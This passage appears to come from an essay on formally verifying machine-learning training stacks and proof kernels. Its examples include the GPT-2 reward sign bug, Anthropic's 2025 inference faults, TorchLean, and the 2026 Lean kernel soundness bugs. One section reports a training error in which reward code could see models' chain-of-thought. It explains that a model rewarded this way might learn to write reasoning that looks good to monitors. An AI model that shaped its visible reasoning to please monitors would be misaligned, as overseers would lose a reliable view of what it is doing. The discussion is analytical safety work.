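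Other faults make the system learn a different task. Suppose a program stores three predictions in a row and their three targets, 1, 2 and 3, in a column. When the program subtracts one from the other, many libraries expand both into a three-by-three table, which compares every prediction with every target. The average squared difference is then smallest when all three predictions are 2, so the model learns to ignore its input and give the average answer. A proof that the program computes gradients correctly would not catch this, because the program correctly computes the gradient of the wrong loss. A specification that separately defined the loss as a sum over each prediction and its own target would catch it.

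George and colleagues report that faults like these are common in deep learning software, citing three empirical studies from 2019 to 2021 by Islam, Humbatova, Shen and their colleagues. The faults include unintended expansions, conversions between number formats, wrong masks and padding, and mismatched preprocessing. Another study they cite, by Wu and colleagues, found that errors in array shapes were among the most common and often caused crashes. Developers notice a crash immediately, but a silent fault is reported only after someone notices that a working system should be working better. Any count based on reported bugs is therefore a lower limit for silent faults. The studies are also older than most of the software that now trains large models.

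Developers' own accounts can't fill this gap, but they do show how such faults arise and how long they last.

### The reversed reward sign

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives the company's own account of the bug that reversed the reward. The account implies that two sign changes occurred together. Here β sets the size of the penalty for drifting away from natural language:

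```
intended objective:            rating − β · drift
objective with signs reversed: −rating + β · drift
objective that ran:            −rating − β · drift
```

The middle line rewards drift, so anyone who read a sample would have noticed the problem. The other sign change restored the penalty, so the text stayed readable.

Certigrad's theorem would have held throughout this run, because the bottom line has a gradient like any other. To catch the error, the specification has to state the objective independently of the code, since a reward copied from the program would have the same wrong sign. For example, the specification could require that of two texts with equal drift, the higher-rated one gets the higher reward.

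A test that compared one well-rated text with one badly rated text would also have found this bug, so the case supports writing the requirement down more than it supports proving that the code meets it. OpenAI suggested an even simpler safeguard that would have let anyone rating the samples halt the run. It was modelled on the cord that Toyota workers can pull to stop a production line.

### The Claude faults of 2025

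In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the software that ran the models, rather than in their trained weights.

One fault sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4, at first about 0.8%, to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic between servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others. The missing specification is that every request goes to a server configured for its length. This requirement involves no machine learning, and a proof about the model's own program would not cover it.

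Another fault began on 25 August with a misconfiguration of servers that used TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. An optimisation meant to speed up text generation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (words or pieces of words) that should have been very unlikely. Some replies to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The natural specification here is refinement, which requires the fast program's probabilities to match those of a slow, simple one within a stated tolerance.

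Claude generates text by computing a probability for every possible next token, discarding the least likely ones and choosing at random among the rest. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and engineers added a workaround. They later traced the problem to a compiler called XLA. The program computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler was allowed to convert some steps to 32 bits for speed, so different parts of the program could identify different tokens as the most probable.

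A simplified example shows how extra precision can cause errors. Suppose the highest token probability is 0.4005, which rounds to about 0.4004 in the 16-bit format that Claude uses. If one step finds the maximum in 32 bits, and a second step keeps only tokens whose 16-bit probability is at least that maximum, the second step discards the most probable token.

In late August engineers rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. The workaround had been hiding a different bug, in the approximate method the program used to find the most probable tokens quickly. The method was allowed to miss some of the less probable ones, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations the compiled version returned completely wrong results. The same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor. On TPUs the bug came and went depending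 on which operations ran before or after the method, and even on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed that the bug had affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought that it might have affected two other models.

The specification requires only that the set of candidates always contain the most probable token. The source program could have been proved to meet it despite the bug, because the fault was in the compiler's translation. Catching the bug by proof would have required a verified compiler for TPUs or a proof about the compiled code. A run-time check would take less work, since finding a maximum takes only one pass through the list, but adding the check might have again changed the conditions under which the bug appeared. Anthropic switched to the exact method, which turned out to slow the system less than it used to.

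Before each change, the company ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and tried the change on a small group of servers. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, such as a stray Thai word, and still answers most benchmark questions correctly. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that users were complaining about.

### Reward code that could read the reasoning

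The training error that Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 broke the rule that a model's reward should not depend on its written reasoning. Researchers read this reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. A model rewarded for it might learn to write reasoning that looks good, and the researchers would learn less from it. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the affected 8% of episodes came from operating a computer through its screen, office work and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. In some cases the reasoning reached models that score answers according to human preferences.

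The same error affected the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It would go unnoticed in an ordinary training run, because rewards go up whether or not the scoring code can see the reasoning. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed how the models reason. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* adds that a separate, earlier error had exposed reasoning in far fewer episodes during the training of Opus 4.6, and argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process then.

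The requirement that the reward not change when only the reasoning changes is what security researchers call a non-interference property, and there are well-developed ways to prove it. The simplest is to write a reward function that takes the final answer and the task results as inputs, but not the reasoning. A type checker, which checks that each function receives the kind of data it expects, would then reject any program that passes in the reasoning. This works only if the program stores reasoning and answers as different types of data. If both are in one string of text, someone has to prove, for every training environment, that the code separating them never passes any reasoning to the reward function.

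Even that proof would cover only the reward, not the selection of training data. Anthropic mentions another exception to its rule, in which some of the example conversations used in supervised training came from earlier models and had passed through filters with access to the reasoning. A filter that discards a conversation because of its reasoning also influences what the next model learns.

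## How much of a modern training stack can be brought under proof?

A large training run depends on many layers of software. One program defines the model and its loss, and another computes the gradients. A compiler rewrites the calculation to run faster. GPU kernels, small programs that each run one numerical operation on a graphics processor, do the arithmetic. Other code divides the work among many devices. Certigrad's theorem covers only the gradients. TorchLean, a Lean library built by George and colleagues, is the broadest attempt so far to describe several of these layers in one proof assistant.

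Users work with TorchLean much as they would with PyTorch. They assemble a model from layers, choose a loss and run a training loop. TorchLean turns the model into a computation graph, and the training code, the gradient theorem and the tools for analysing trained models all use that graph. Users therefore don't have to export a copy of the model that might differ from the original.

### One graph for training and proof

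Each node of the graph records an operation, the earlier nodes that feed it and the shape of its output. A layer that computes max(0, Wx + b) might become:

```
node 0   input x                        shape [2]
node 1   weights W                      shape [3, 2]
node 2   bias b                         shape [3]
node 3   W · x     from nodes 1 and 0   shape [3]
node 4   add       from nodes 3 and 2   shape [3]
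node 5   ReLU      from node 4          shape [3]
```

A node can use only nodes with lower numbers, so the graph has no loops and the computer can work through it in order. Proofs can follow the same order to show that if the inputs have some property and every operation preserves it, the whole graph has it. But a program that repeats a step until some value is small enough has no single graph. TorchLean handles loops by unrolling them to a fixed length.

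Users can also run a model one operation at a time, as PyTorch normally does, while TorchLean records the run. George and colleagues proved that every such run corresponds to a graph with the same values and gradients. TorchLean can instead translate a model into a graph before running it, but they proved this translation correct only for a restricted class of forward programs and left the general theorem to future work.

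TorchLean has since added a Python interface. According to its current README, *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, a programmer can add one line above a PyTorch or JAX model to have TorchLean capture its computation as a graph and check the graph's structure and types. PyTorch or JAX still runs the model. According to the README, these checks don't prove that the graph matches the Python program, so tracing can still produce an exported copy that differs from the original.

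### Shapes, masks and objectives

In TorchLean, the type of a tensor (an array of numbers) includes its shape. A value of type `Tensor Float [4, 2]` has four rows and two columns, and if a program adds it to a tensor of another shape, Lean rejects the program before it runs. This would prevent the fault in which subtracting a column of targets from a row of predictions produced a three-by-three table. The row has shape [1, 3] and the column [3, 1], so a programmer who wanted the table would have to expand both explicitly.

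The types of a model's weights and gradients include their shapes, so an optimiser can't apply a gradient to a weight tensor of a different shape. These types don't prevent mix-ups between tensors of the same shape, so a program that swapped the biases of two 64-neuron layers would still compile.

Masks need their own specifications, and TorchLean has some. Its definition of attention gives masked positions exactly zero weight. For several kinds of sequence model, the library also specifies that later inputs can't change earlier outputs, which would rule out a mask that is off by one.

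George and colleagues treat objectives the same way. In one family of methods, a model predicts hidden parts of an image from the visible parts, and only the parts the programmer selects count towards the loss. They proved that changing an unselected part of the target leaves the loss unchanged. They did not try to prove that the model learns anything useful by minimising this loss.

### What the gradient theorem requires

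Certigrad's specification was about an average over random draws. TorchLean's gradient theorem is about graphs without randomness, but it allows several outputs. Such a graph has no single gradient. Instead it has a Jacobian, a table D of the rate at which each output changes with each input. Backpropagation starts from a list of numbers ȳ, called the seed, which sets how much each output counts. For a graph G with inputs x, the theorem is:

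```
backprop(G, x, ȳ)  =  D(x)ᵀ · ȳ
```

Here D(x)ᵀ is the transpose of the Jacobian, also called the adjoint of the derivative. If the only output is a loss and the seed is 1, the result is the ordinary gradient.

Take a graph with inputs x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3 and outputs x₁·x₂ and x₁ + x₂, and let the second output count ten times as much as the first:

```
D = | 3  2 |      ȳ = |  1 |      Dᵀ · ȳ = | 3·1 + 1·10 |  =  | 13 |
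    | 1  1 |          | 10 |               | 2·1 + 1·10 |     | 12 |
```

Backpropagation reaches the same answer by working backwards. The product contributes 3 to the entry for x₁ and the sum contributes 10. The program must add them because both outputs use x₁. If it overwrote one with the other, it would return 3 or 10 instead of 13.

The proof begins with an identity that needs no calculus. If a nudge to the inputs is followed forwards and the change in each output is weighted by the seed, the weighted changes add up to the dot product of the nudge and the result of backpropagation. In the example, nudging x₁ alone changes the outputs at rates 3 and 1, so the total is 3·1 + 1·10 = 13, which matches the backpropagation result for x₁. George and colleagues proved this identity for whole graphs, then used the calculus in mathlib to show that the forward rates are true derivatives.

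The theorem assumes that each operation's derivative rule is correct, which has to be proved separately for each one. The rules for addition, multiplication and exp are correct everywhere. The rule for ReLU is correct except at 0, the rule for log at positive inputs, the rule for division when the divisor isn't 0, and the rule for max when there is no tie. At the excluded points, the program follows a fixed convention and the theorem doesn't apply. George and colleagues proved that correct operations combine into correct graphs, so anyone who adds an operation has to prove only that operation's rule.

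At the time of the paper, these results covered unmasked attention and some parts of a transformer, but not a complete GPT-style model. Coverage of individual operations has since grown. According to TorchLean's README, the operators with a fixed number of inputs have 166 inputs in total, and the gradient for each input has a Lean proof. The system rejects trivial proofs, such as a proof that a gradient rule equals itself. In one of the README's examples, a single tactic now proves that the softplus gradient is correct. If the programmer gets the formula wrong, the tactic fails and displays the equations it couldn't prove, much as Lean did in Selsam and colleagues' example.

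TorchLean doesn't replace Certigrad in every respect, because its derivative theorem leaves out random number generation.

### Several kinds of arithmetic

The gradient theorem is about real numbers, but the same graph can also be read in other number systems. Consider a node that adds 1 to 100,000,000:

| Number system | Result | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | 100,000,001 | Theorems about gradients |
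| Real numbers, rounded after each operation | 100,000,000, with an error of at most 4 | Bounds on rounding error |
| Intervals with 32-bit endpoints | Between 100,000,000 and 100,000,008 | Guaranteed ranges |
| A bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic, written in Lean | 100,000,000 | Running programs with fully defined arithmetic |
| The machine's own 32-bit arithmetic | 100,000,000, if the machine follows the standard | Speed |

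George and colleagues proved that the bit-by-bit model agrees with rounded real arithmetic for the core operations, as long as nothing overflows or becomes undefined. They have no such proof for the machine's own arithmetic. Lean passes those calculations to outside code that is opaque to its proof kernel. The floating-point standard also leaves functions such as exp and log largely unspecified, so two machines can follow it and return different values.

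The newer versions narrow the gap between real and rounded arithmetic. According to the README, a tactic now proves a bound on an operator's rounding error from its code. The project also has a bound for a transformer block, but the user must supply limits on the weights and on the exact values at each stage.

### Proved, checked or assumed

A theorem about a graph applies to a training run only if everything between the graph and the hardware behaves as expected. TorchLean is unusually clear about which parts have proofs.

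| Part of the system | Status |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation returns the adjoint derivative over the real numbers | Proved where each operation meets its conditions |
| The Lean model of 32-bit arithmetic rounds correctly | Proved for core operations on finite values |
| Translating a model into a graph preserves its meaning | Proved for a restricted class of forward programs |
| A graph captured from Python has consistent structure and types | Checked at capture |
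| Bounds from an outside tool follow from the graph | Checked when a Lean program recomputes them |
| The hardware matches the Lean model of 32-bit arithmetic | Assumed |
| GPU kernels carry out the operations in the graph | Assumed, with tests |

The last assumption is a large one, because GPU kernels do most of the arithmetic in a modern training run. TorchLean states a contract for each kernel. Given inputs of the right shape, number format and memory layout, the result should agree with the specified operation exactly or within a tolerance. Tests can support this claim for particular inputs.

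FlashAttention computes attention quickly by working in blocks, without storing the full table of weights. George and colleagues have a theorem that their FlashAttention operator equals ordinary attention, but a reader could easily overestimate what the proof covers. In their printed code outline, the operator's definition ignores the block sizes and simply calls ordinary attention, so Lean accepts the theorem immediately. A compiler can use the theorem to replace one operator with the other in a graph. George and colleagues point out that it doesn't show that any GPU kernel is correct.

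### What "verified" means in the experiments

George and colleagues tested TorchLean on a classifier that labels 8-by-8 images of digits. The classifier has no hidden layers, so each of its ten scores is a weighted sum of 64 pixels. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly. For 318 of the 360, a checker in Lean certified that no change of up to 0.02 in each pixel would alter the prediction. At least 31 correctly classified images therefore got no certificate, though some of them may be robust too, because the check can fail even when no such change would alter the prediction. Each check took about 0.03 milliseconds on average, but the model has only 640 weights.

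A harder test, in the format of an annual competition for verification tools, used 30 properties of networks trained on larger images of digits. TorchLean's methods push ranges of possible values through the network. The simplest established none of the properties, the best established 6, and an external tool established 13.

The paper describes TorchLean's own results as verified by Lean, but this run used the machine's 64-bit floating point for speed, and no proof kernel checked the arithmetic. A program written in Lean computed bounds and reported that six properties held. According to the README, when a checker accepts a certificate, this establishes only that the checker accepted it. Concluding that the network has the property also requires a theorem that the checker accepts only true claims, and that theorem's assumptions must hold. For a Lean proof about the particular network, the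 proof kernel must also check the acceptance.

"Verified" here means that a program with a precise mathematical design returned "safe", and that its users trust that the computer's rounding did not change the answer. This is useful evidence, but weaker than a theorem about the network. The external tool's 13 results have less support from Lean, because George and colleagues would count them as TorchLean results only after the Lean checker had recomputed the bounds.

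Using the bit-by-bit arithmetic instead makes the calculation fully explicit but much slower. George and colleagues trained a neural controller together with a function that behaves like energy. If the function's value falls along every path the controlled system can take, the system settles down. One stage searches for points where the value does not fall and adjusts the networks. This stage took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean, roughly 80,000 times longer. In PyTorch, 9 of 10 candidate points had a positive loss, compared with 7 of 10 in TorchLean.

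Most of the delay presumably comes from simulating every floating-point operation in software. The current version can instead use the processor's native arithmetic, or a GPU through LibTorch (the C++ library underneath PyTorch), but both options rely on the assumptions at the bottom of the table above. The README gives no new figures for these three experiments. George and colleagues suggest training large models elsewhere and importing the weights. Lean could then check properties of the finished model, but the gradient theorem would no longer apply to the program that trained the model.

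### Splitting a matrix product

A narrower approach is to prove that an optimised program computes the same thing as a plain one. The plain program serves as the specification, as de Moura recommends, so nobody has to formalise what the model is for, or even what its gradients are.

Matrix products are a good example, since large models consist mostly of them and developers routinely divide them among devices. Let A be a matrix with two rows and four columns, and B a column of four numbers:

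```
A = | 1  2  3  4 |        B = (1, 1, 2, 2)        A·B = (17, 41)
    | 5  6  7  8 |
```

One device takes the left half of A and the upper half of B, and another takes the rest. Each computes a partial product, and then they add the results:

```
device 1:   (1·1 + 2·1,  5·1 + 6·1)   =   ( 3, 11)
device 2:   (3·2 + 4·2,  7·2 + 8·2)   =   (14, 30)
total:                                    (17, 41)
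```

A test could confirm this for a few matrices. To prove it for all of them, replace the numbers with symbols. For each row i:

```
a_i1·b₁ + a_i2·b₂ + a_i3·b₃ + a_i4·b₄  =  (a_i1·b₁ + a_i2·b₂) + (a_i3·b₃ + a_i4·b₄)
```

The two sides differ only in their grouping, so they are equal for all real numbers.

Suppose the layer also adds a bias c, and both devices add it before combining their results. The total then contains 2c instead of c, so no rule of algebra can make the two formulas match. Training could hide this fault by learning a bias half as large.

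In 32-bit arithmetic, even the correct split can change the answer. If the first row of A becomes (16,777,216, 0, 0.5, 0.5), the four products to be added are 16,777,216, 0, 1 and 1. A single device that adds them from left to right loses each 1 to rounding and returns 16,777,216. With two devices, the second adds 1 + 1 first, and the total is 16,777,218, the exact answer. A checker that required identical bits would reject the split program even though it is more accurate here. Proofs of equivalence can therefore usually show only that the programs are equal over the real numbers or agree within a stated tolerance.

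### Whole training plans

Lu, Miao and colleagues presented TrainVerify in 2025 to check how developers distribute the training of large language models. It takes a logical description of the model as its specification and proves that a plan for running the model on many devices is mathematically equivalent to that description, according to *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026).

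Comparing every number in a large model symbolically would be impractical, so TrainVerify works in stages and shrinks the tensors. If each stage of the distributed plan turns equal inputs into equal outputs, the whole plan does too, and the verifier can check one stage at a time. Shrinking relies on the program treating every column alike, because then an argument for splitting a product with four columns also works for one with 16,384. A program with a special case for column 10,000 could pass the small check and still be wrong, so a verifier of this kind also needs an argument that the small version represents the large one.

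These techniques are meant to let TrainVerify handle frontier models, which are far larger than anything in TorchLean's experiments. TrainVerify's correspondingly narrow conclusion is that a plan for dividing the work preserves the mathematics of the logical description, including any mistakes in it. Because the equivalence is proved over real numbers, it does not account for rounding.

Another family of tools, including Aerify, Entangle and Scalify, compares computation graphs by rewriting them. These tools group equivalent versions of an expression in a data structure called an e-graph. Given the rule x·(y + z) = x·y + x·z, for example, the tool puts both forms in one group. It keeps applying rules, and if the plain program and the optimised one end up in the same group, they are equivalent. If they don't, the programs may be different, or the tool may lack a rule that connects them. *Verify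 Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* addresses the problem of missing rules by discovering rules during verification. Unlike TrainVerify, it compares versions of one model written in different frameworks, which is closer to the problem of one program generating text while another computes the gradients.

### Compilers

A compiler applies rewriting rules to every model it processes, so one faulty rule can damage many models. Proving the rules correct once could protect every model. TensorRight, a 2025 system by Arora, Lu and colleagues that *Racer* (2026) cites, automates such proofs for rewrites of tensor graphs. A typical rule might replace (AB)ᵀ, the transpose of a product, with BᵀAᵀ, and its proof has to cover matrices of every permitted size.

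A compiler built on correct rewrite rules can still be wrong, because it must also recognise where each rule applies, choose number formats and generate processor instructions. CompCert's proof covers the translation from C to assembly language, which is a much stronger result than a library of proved rewrites.

Projects that generate their training programs from proofs still depend on the compiler being correct. *Lean 4 → MLIR → GPU*, the companion code to *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, produces a single graph containing the forward calculation, loss, gradients and optimiser. Lean checks the gradients over the real numbers, but a compiler that the project trusts without proof then turns the graph into a GPU program. The XLA fault that affected Claude also arose in a compiler, so a proof of this kind would not have prevented it.

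### GPU kernels

Developers work hard to make GPU kernels faster, and they increasingly ask language models to write them. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) introduced Volta, a tool that checks whether two kernels are equivalent. One of its developers is Alex Aiken, who proposed certified inference programs in 2015.

The calculation at the heart of FlashAttention shows why an optimised GPU kernel may look nothing like its specification. Ordinary attention turns scores s₁, s₂, … into weights proportional to exp(s₁), exp(s₂), … and takes the weighted average of some values v₁, v₂, …. Large scores would make exp overflow, so programs subtract the largest score from all of them. The fast method reads the scores in blocks and doesn't know the largest one in advance. It keeps the largest score so far, m, along with a running total of the weights and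 a weighted sum of the values, and rescales both totals whenever m rises. With scores 1 and 3 and values 10 and 20:

```
after score 1:  m = 1   weights = 1                  sum = 10
after score 3:  m = 3   weights = exp(−2)·1 + 1      sum = exp(−2)·10 + 20
result:         (exp(−2)·10 + 20) / (exp(−2) + 1)  ≈  18.81
```

Multiplying the top and bottom of the result by exp(3) gives (exp(1)·10 + exp(3)·20) / (exp(1) + exp(3)), which is ordinary attention. A program that forgot to rescale would return (10 + 20)/2 = 15. Its output would still be correct whenever the largest score came first, so a test with badly chosen inputs could miss the fault.

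A checker for GPU kernels must also deal with data races, in which the result depends on which thread reaches a memory location first, so the program has no single output to compare. For example, if two threads each add 1 to a total of 5, both may read 5 before either writes its answer back, and the total becomes 6 instead of 7.

Driscoll and colleagues show that Volta is sound, meaning that it never declares two GPU kernels equivalent when they are not. It is also complete for a defined class of programs, so it recognises every equivalent pair in that class. They used it to verify matrix products, convolutions and several kinds of attention, in versions that people, language models and compilers had optimised. They describe Volta as the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. That claim depends on how strictly one defines such a checker, because *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026) cites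 2014 work by Collingbourne, Cadar and Kelly on cross-checking parallel floating-point code symbolically.

*The Output-Space Hypothesis* also cites Kuiper, a system for writing GPU programs together with their proofs. Kuiper combines types that can depend on values, like TorchLean's shapes, with separation logic, a method for reasoning about which part of memory each piece of a program may use. This approach requires more work from the programmer than comparing two finished programs does.

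Equivalence checking needs a plain reference version that can be trusted. *Racer*, which uses symbolic equivalence checking to look for bugs in GPU kernels, reports that AI agents helped to construct its reference versions and investigate possible bugs. That saves labour, but somebody still has to decide which is wrong when a kernel and its reference version disagree, and both may reflect the same misunderstanding even when they agree.

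### Joining the proofs

In principle, these results could fit together. TorchLean could supply a plain graph with proved gradients, a tool like TrainVerify could show that the distributed plan matches the graph, and Volta could show that each GPU kernel matches its operation. George and colleagues name verified GPU kernels as one way to eventually replace their assumptions about native code.

Proofs from different tools can be combined only if the tools define each operation the same way. When every position in attention is masked, for example, the weights must add up to 1 but no position can receive any weight, so one tool might define the result as zeros and another as an error value. Each tool's theorem could then be correct under its own definition while the combined conclusion is false.

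Rounding errors can also compound, because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. If each step could magnify earlier errors by 1%, an error from the beginning might grow about 21,000-fold over 1,000 steps. A bound on the final weights would then be far too loose to use, even if every step were accurate. A more attainable specification would require each update to be within a stated distance of the exact update computed from the machine's current weights. Two runs that meet this specification could still produce different models, but a tight enough bound would expose a doubled bias or a missing rescaling at the step where it happened.

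## How far can the proof assistant itself be trusted?

Certigrad's gradient theorem, Zhang's convergence proof and the operator rules in TorchLean all depend on Lean accepting only valid proofs. Lean is a program, and it has had bugs. Proof assistants limit the damage bugs can do by having a small proof kernel check the proofs their larger tools find. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), which describes a large mathematical collaboration in Lean, calls the kernel the smallest and most trusted piece of the system.

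### Searching and checking

Checking an answer is usually much easier than finding it. Finding the factors of 8,051 may take a while, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 with one multiplication, whether the factors came from a clever method or a guess. Kang and Kim (2026) explain in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that "this sentence has a proof" is a claim that something exists, so one valid proof is enough to establish it. A language model can therefore propose a thousand bad proofs for every good one, as long as the kernel rejects the bad ones.

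The claim that a kernel never accepts a bad proof covers every possible input, so one counterexample refutes it, but no number of successful checks establishes it. Kang and Kim prove that a cleverer search for faults can't change this. Under mild assumptions, any program that searches other programs for violations, and stops after some computable number of attempts, will report "none found" for infinitely many programs that have one. If it were wrong about only finitely many, adding a table of those exceptions would let it classify every program correctly, which Turing's work on the halting problem rules out. The result applies to general methods, so it doesn't rule out a proof that one particular kernel is sound.

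A defence that takes less work is to check each proof again with different software. Lean can export a finished proof as data for a separately written kernel to check. Two such kernels are nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and lean4lean, which copies part of its design from the official kernel. Another tool, comparator, checks that a submitted proof establishes the intended statement and uses only permitted axioms.

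Suppose a bad proof had one chance in a thousand of passing each of two kernels. If the kernels failed independently, it would have one chance in a million of passing both. But an author who knows of a fault in each kernel can write a single proof that exploits both faults and passes every time.

### What a logic cannot prove about itself

Even a perfect kernel shows only that a theorem follows from the rules of its logic. If those rules were inconsistent, every statement would follow from them, as happened with the axiom x/x = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent theory can prove its own consistency if it contains enough arithmetic and a program can check its proofs.

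The argument starts from the fact that a proof is a finite string of symbols. One can code such strings as numbers, which allows a theory T to express statements about its own proofs. Gödel found a sentence G for which T proves:

```
G   ↔   "T has no proof of G"
```

If T proved G, that proof could be checked within T, so T would also prove "T has a proof of G". By the equivalence, that statement is equivalent to the negation of G, so T would be inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, it has no proof of G. T contains enough arithmetic to reproduce this reasoning, so it proves "if T is consistent, then G". If T also proved that it was consistent, it would prove G and so, by the first step, be inconsistent.

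Lean's logic contains far more arithmetic than this argument requires. Even if the logic could prove its own consistency, the proof would give no reason to trust it, because an inconsistent logic proves every sentence, including the one asserting its consistency. A stronger logic can prove the consistency of a weaker one, but then people have to trust the stronger logic.

Kang and Kim nevertheless consider verification worthwhile. Many safety theorems state that some bad event never happens, and these can be trusted as long as the logic is consistent. Suppose T proved such a theorem, but the event could happen on some finite run of the program. Then a step-by-step calculation of that run would give a proof in T that the event happens, so T would be inconsistent. The safety proofs of any number of programs can therefore rest on the single assumption of consistency, which logicians have studied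 for about a century.

People also need to know that the checking program implements its logic correctly, and this can be proved. *Candle* (2025) presents a verified clone of HOL Light, a proof assistant for higher-order logic. Candle's main theorem states that every fact exported by the running machine code is valid in that logic. The proof covers the compiler, which runs inside Candle. The CakeML tools underlying Candle also include verified memory management and large-number arithmetic, according to CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking*. Lean users have to trust the corresponding parts of their system.

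This doesn't contradict Gödel, because a proof that Candle exports only valid facts must assume more than higher-order logic provides. People must also trust the processor, the proof assistant that checked the theorem about Candle, and the formal definitions of the logic and the input parser. Candle can't check Lean's proofs directly, because Lean uses a different, richer logic. lean4lean is an unfinished attempt to verify a kernel for Lean's own logic.

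### The kernel faults of 2026

In 2026 people began to use AI systems to search for faults in proof kernels. A search with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found seven in Rocq's kernel. Lean's release notes record a series of repairs from July to September (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, *Lean 4.32.2* and *Lean 4.34.0*, 2026). Each of the faults below could let someone prove False, and therefore any statement.

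| Release | Class of fault | Found by | Effect on other checking tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Missing check for undefined variables | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | None on comparator |
| 28 July | Missing type check in some definitions of data types | Ramana Kumar, with AI help | Comparator and lean4lean had the same weakness; nanoda did not |
| 14 September | Stored results that depended on the order of earlier queries | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | nanoda caught the bad proofs |
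| 14 September | Missing check on the type of a term | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | nanoda accepted the bad proof; lean4lean probably would not |
| 14 September | Overflow of a counter in Lean's runtime | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | None on kernels that don't use the runtime |

Selsam co-wrote Certigrad with two others. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the August release, lists further kernel fixes, including one for another bug that could make comparator give a wrong result unless the user also ran an external checker.

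The fault that Kumar found drew the most attention because he used it to "disprove" the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to settle for nearly a century. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Kumar published his AI-assisted "disproof" on 25 July. Lean accepted it, and so did a copy of nanoda that was a week out of date.

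skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, reproduces long passages from de Moura's own account of what went wrong. The official kernel failed to check one part of a definition. Nanoda did check that part, but the old version had an unrelated fault that made it accept the bad term. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's fault, and its developers had fixed it about a week before anyone reported Lean's. Kumar believed that the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

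Kumar was well placed to point out that unverified kernels are fragile. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* lists him as an author of three of the papers that led to Candle.

The episode supports the use of independent checkers, since the false proof needed a different fault in each kernel and the current version of nanoda would have rejected it. The September faults give weaker support, because in one of them nanoda accepted the same bad proof as the official kernel. Different people had written the two programs in different languages, but that did not make them independent enough for one to catch the other's error.

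Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, responded to the Collatz affair in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*. He said he was not gloating, since Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. Lean and Isabelle differ in what they put in the kernel, as his title suggests. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated data types, and Kumar exploited a fault in those rules. Isabelle builds such types outside its kernel from simpler logical steps, so a mistake there should make a proof fail rather than let a false theorem pass. A new tool, lean-inductive-models, takes Lean some way in this direction by translating its data types into simpler ones. It caught both of the proofs of False that an OpenAI agent built from the first of the September faults.

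### Failures outside the kernel

The two bugs that kirancodes reported in lean-zip, the AI-written compression library, went undetected by its proofs for different reasons. The crash in the archive reader came from a missing specification. The code reserved memory according to the size recorded in the file without checking it, whereas ordinary unzip programs first compare that size with the real one. A theorem that the code never requests more memory than the file justifies would have exposed the missing check, but nobody had thought to state such a theorem.

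The memory fault came from an arithmetic overflow in the runtime code that reserves space for arrays, which is part of the trusted base. kirancodes compares the results with a 2011 study of CompCert, in which random testing found no bugs in the compiler's verified optimisations but found some in its unverified front end.

Lean's kernel also runs on this runtime. The counter overflow fixed in September was a different fault in the same layer, and it was enough to produce a proof of False. A kernel can therefore apply every rule of its logic correctly and still give a wrong answer because of the software beneath it.

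The bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits published also exploited a fault outside the kernel. For a function that extracts part of a text string, Lean has a logical definition, which proofs refer to, and a faster compiled version. The two versions gave different results for some inputs. Lean's `native_decide` tactic runs compiled code and accepts the result as part of a proof, so combining the two results gave a contradiction.

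Lean adds an extra axiom to any theorem that relies on `native_decide`, so the command that lists axioms would have revealed the problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) recommends that tests of AI provers forbid or restrict the tactic, because it requires trusting the whole compiler as well as the kernel. Forbidding it protects only the proof, however. Anyone who runs a proved program still depends on the compiled functions matching their definitions, and in this case one compiled function did not match its definition.

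### What quick repairs show

Defenders of Lean can point out that its developers had a fix for the Collatz fault one hour after receiving the report. According to Trail of Bits, the developers also merged a fix for the memory-safety part of the string fault about three hours after it was reported, and resolved the remaining mismatch within five days. De Moura describes the Collatz fault as a mistake in the implementation, not in the underlying theory. The September faults required deliberately constructed input, so someone checking only their own code would not have triggered them by accident.

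These are good reasons to trust proofs written in good faith. But the repair times are measured from when a fault is reported, and it can do damage before then. Kumar's false proof had been public for three days when the fault was reported. The overflow in the runtime was present in every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, more than two and a half years after the first stable release. Even if developers promptly fix every reported fault, they don't know how many others remain.

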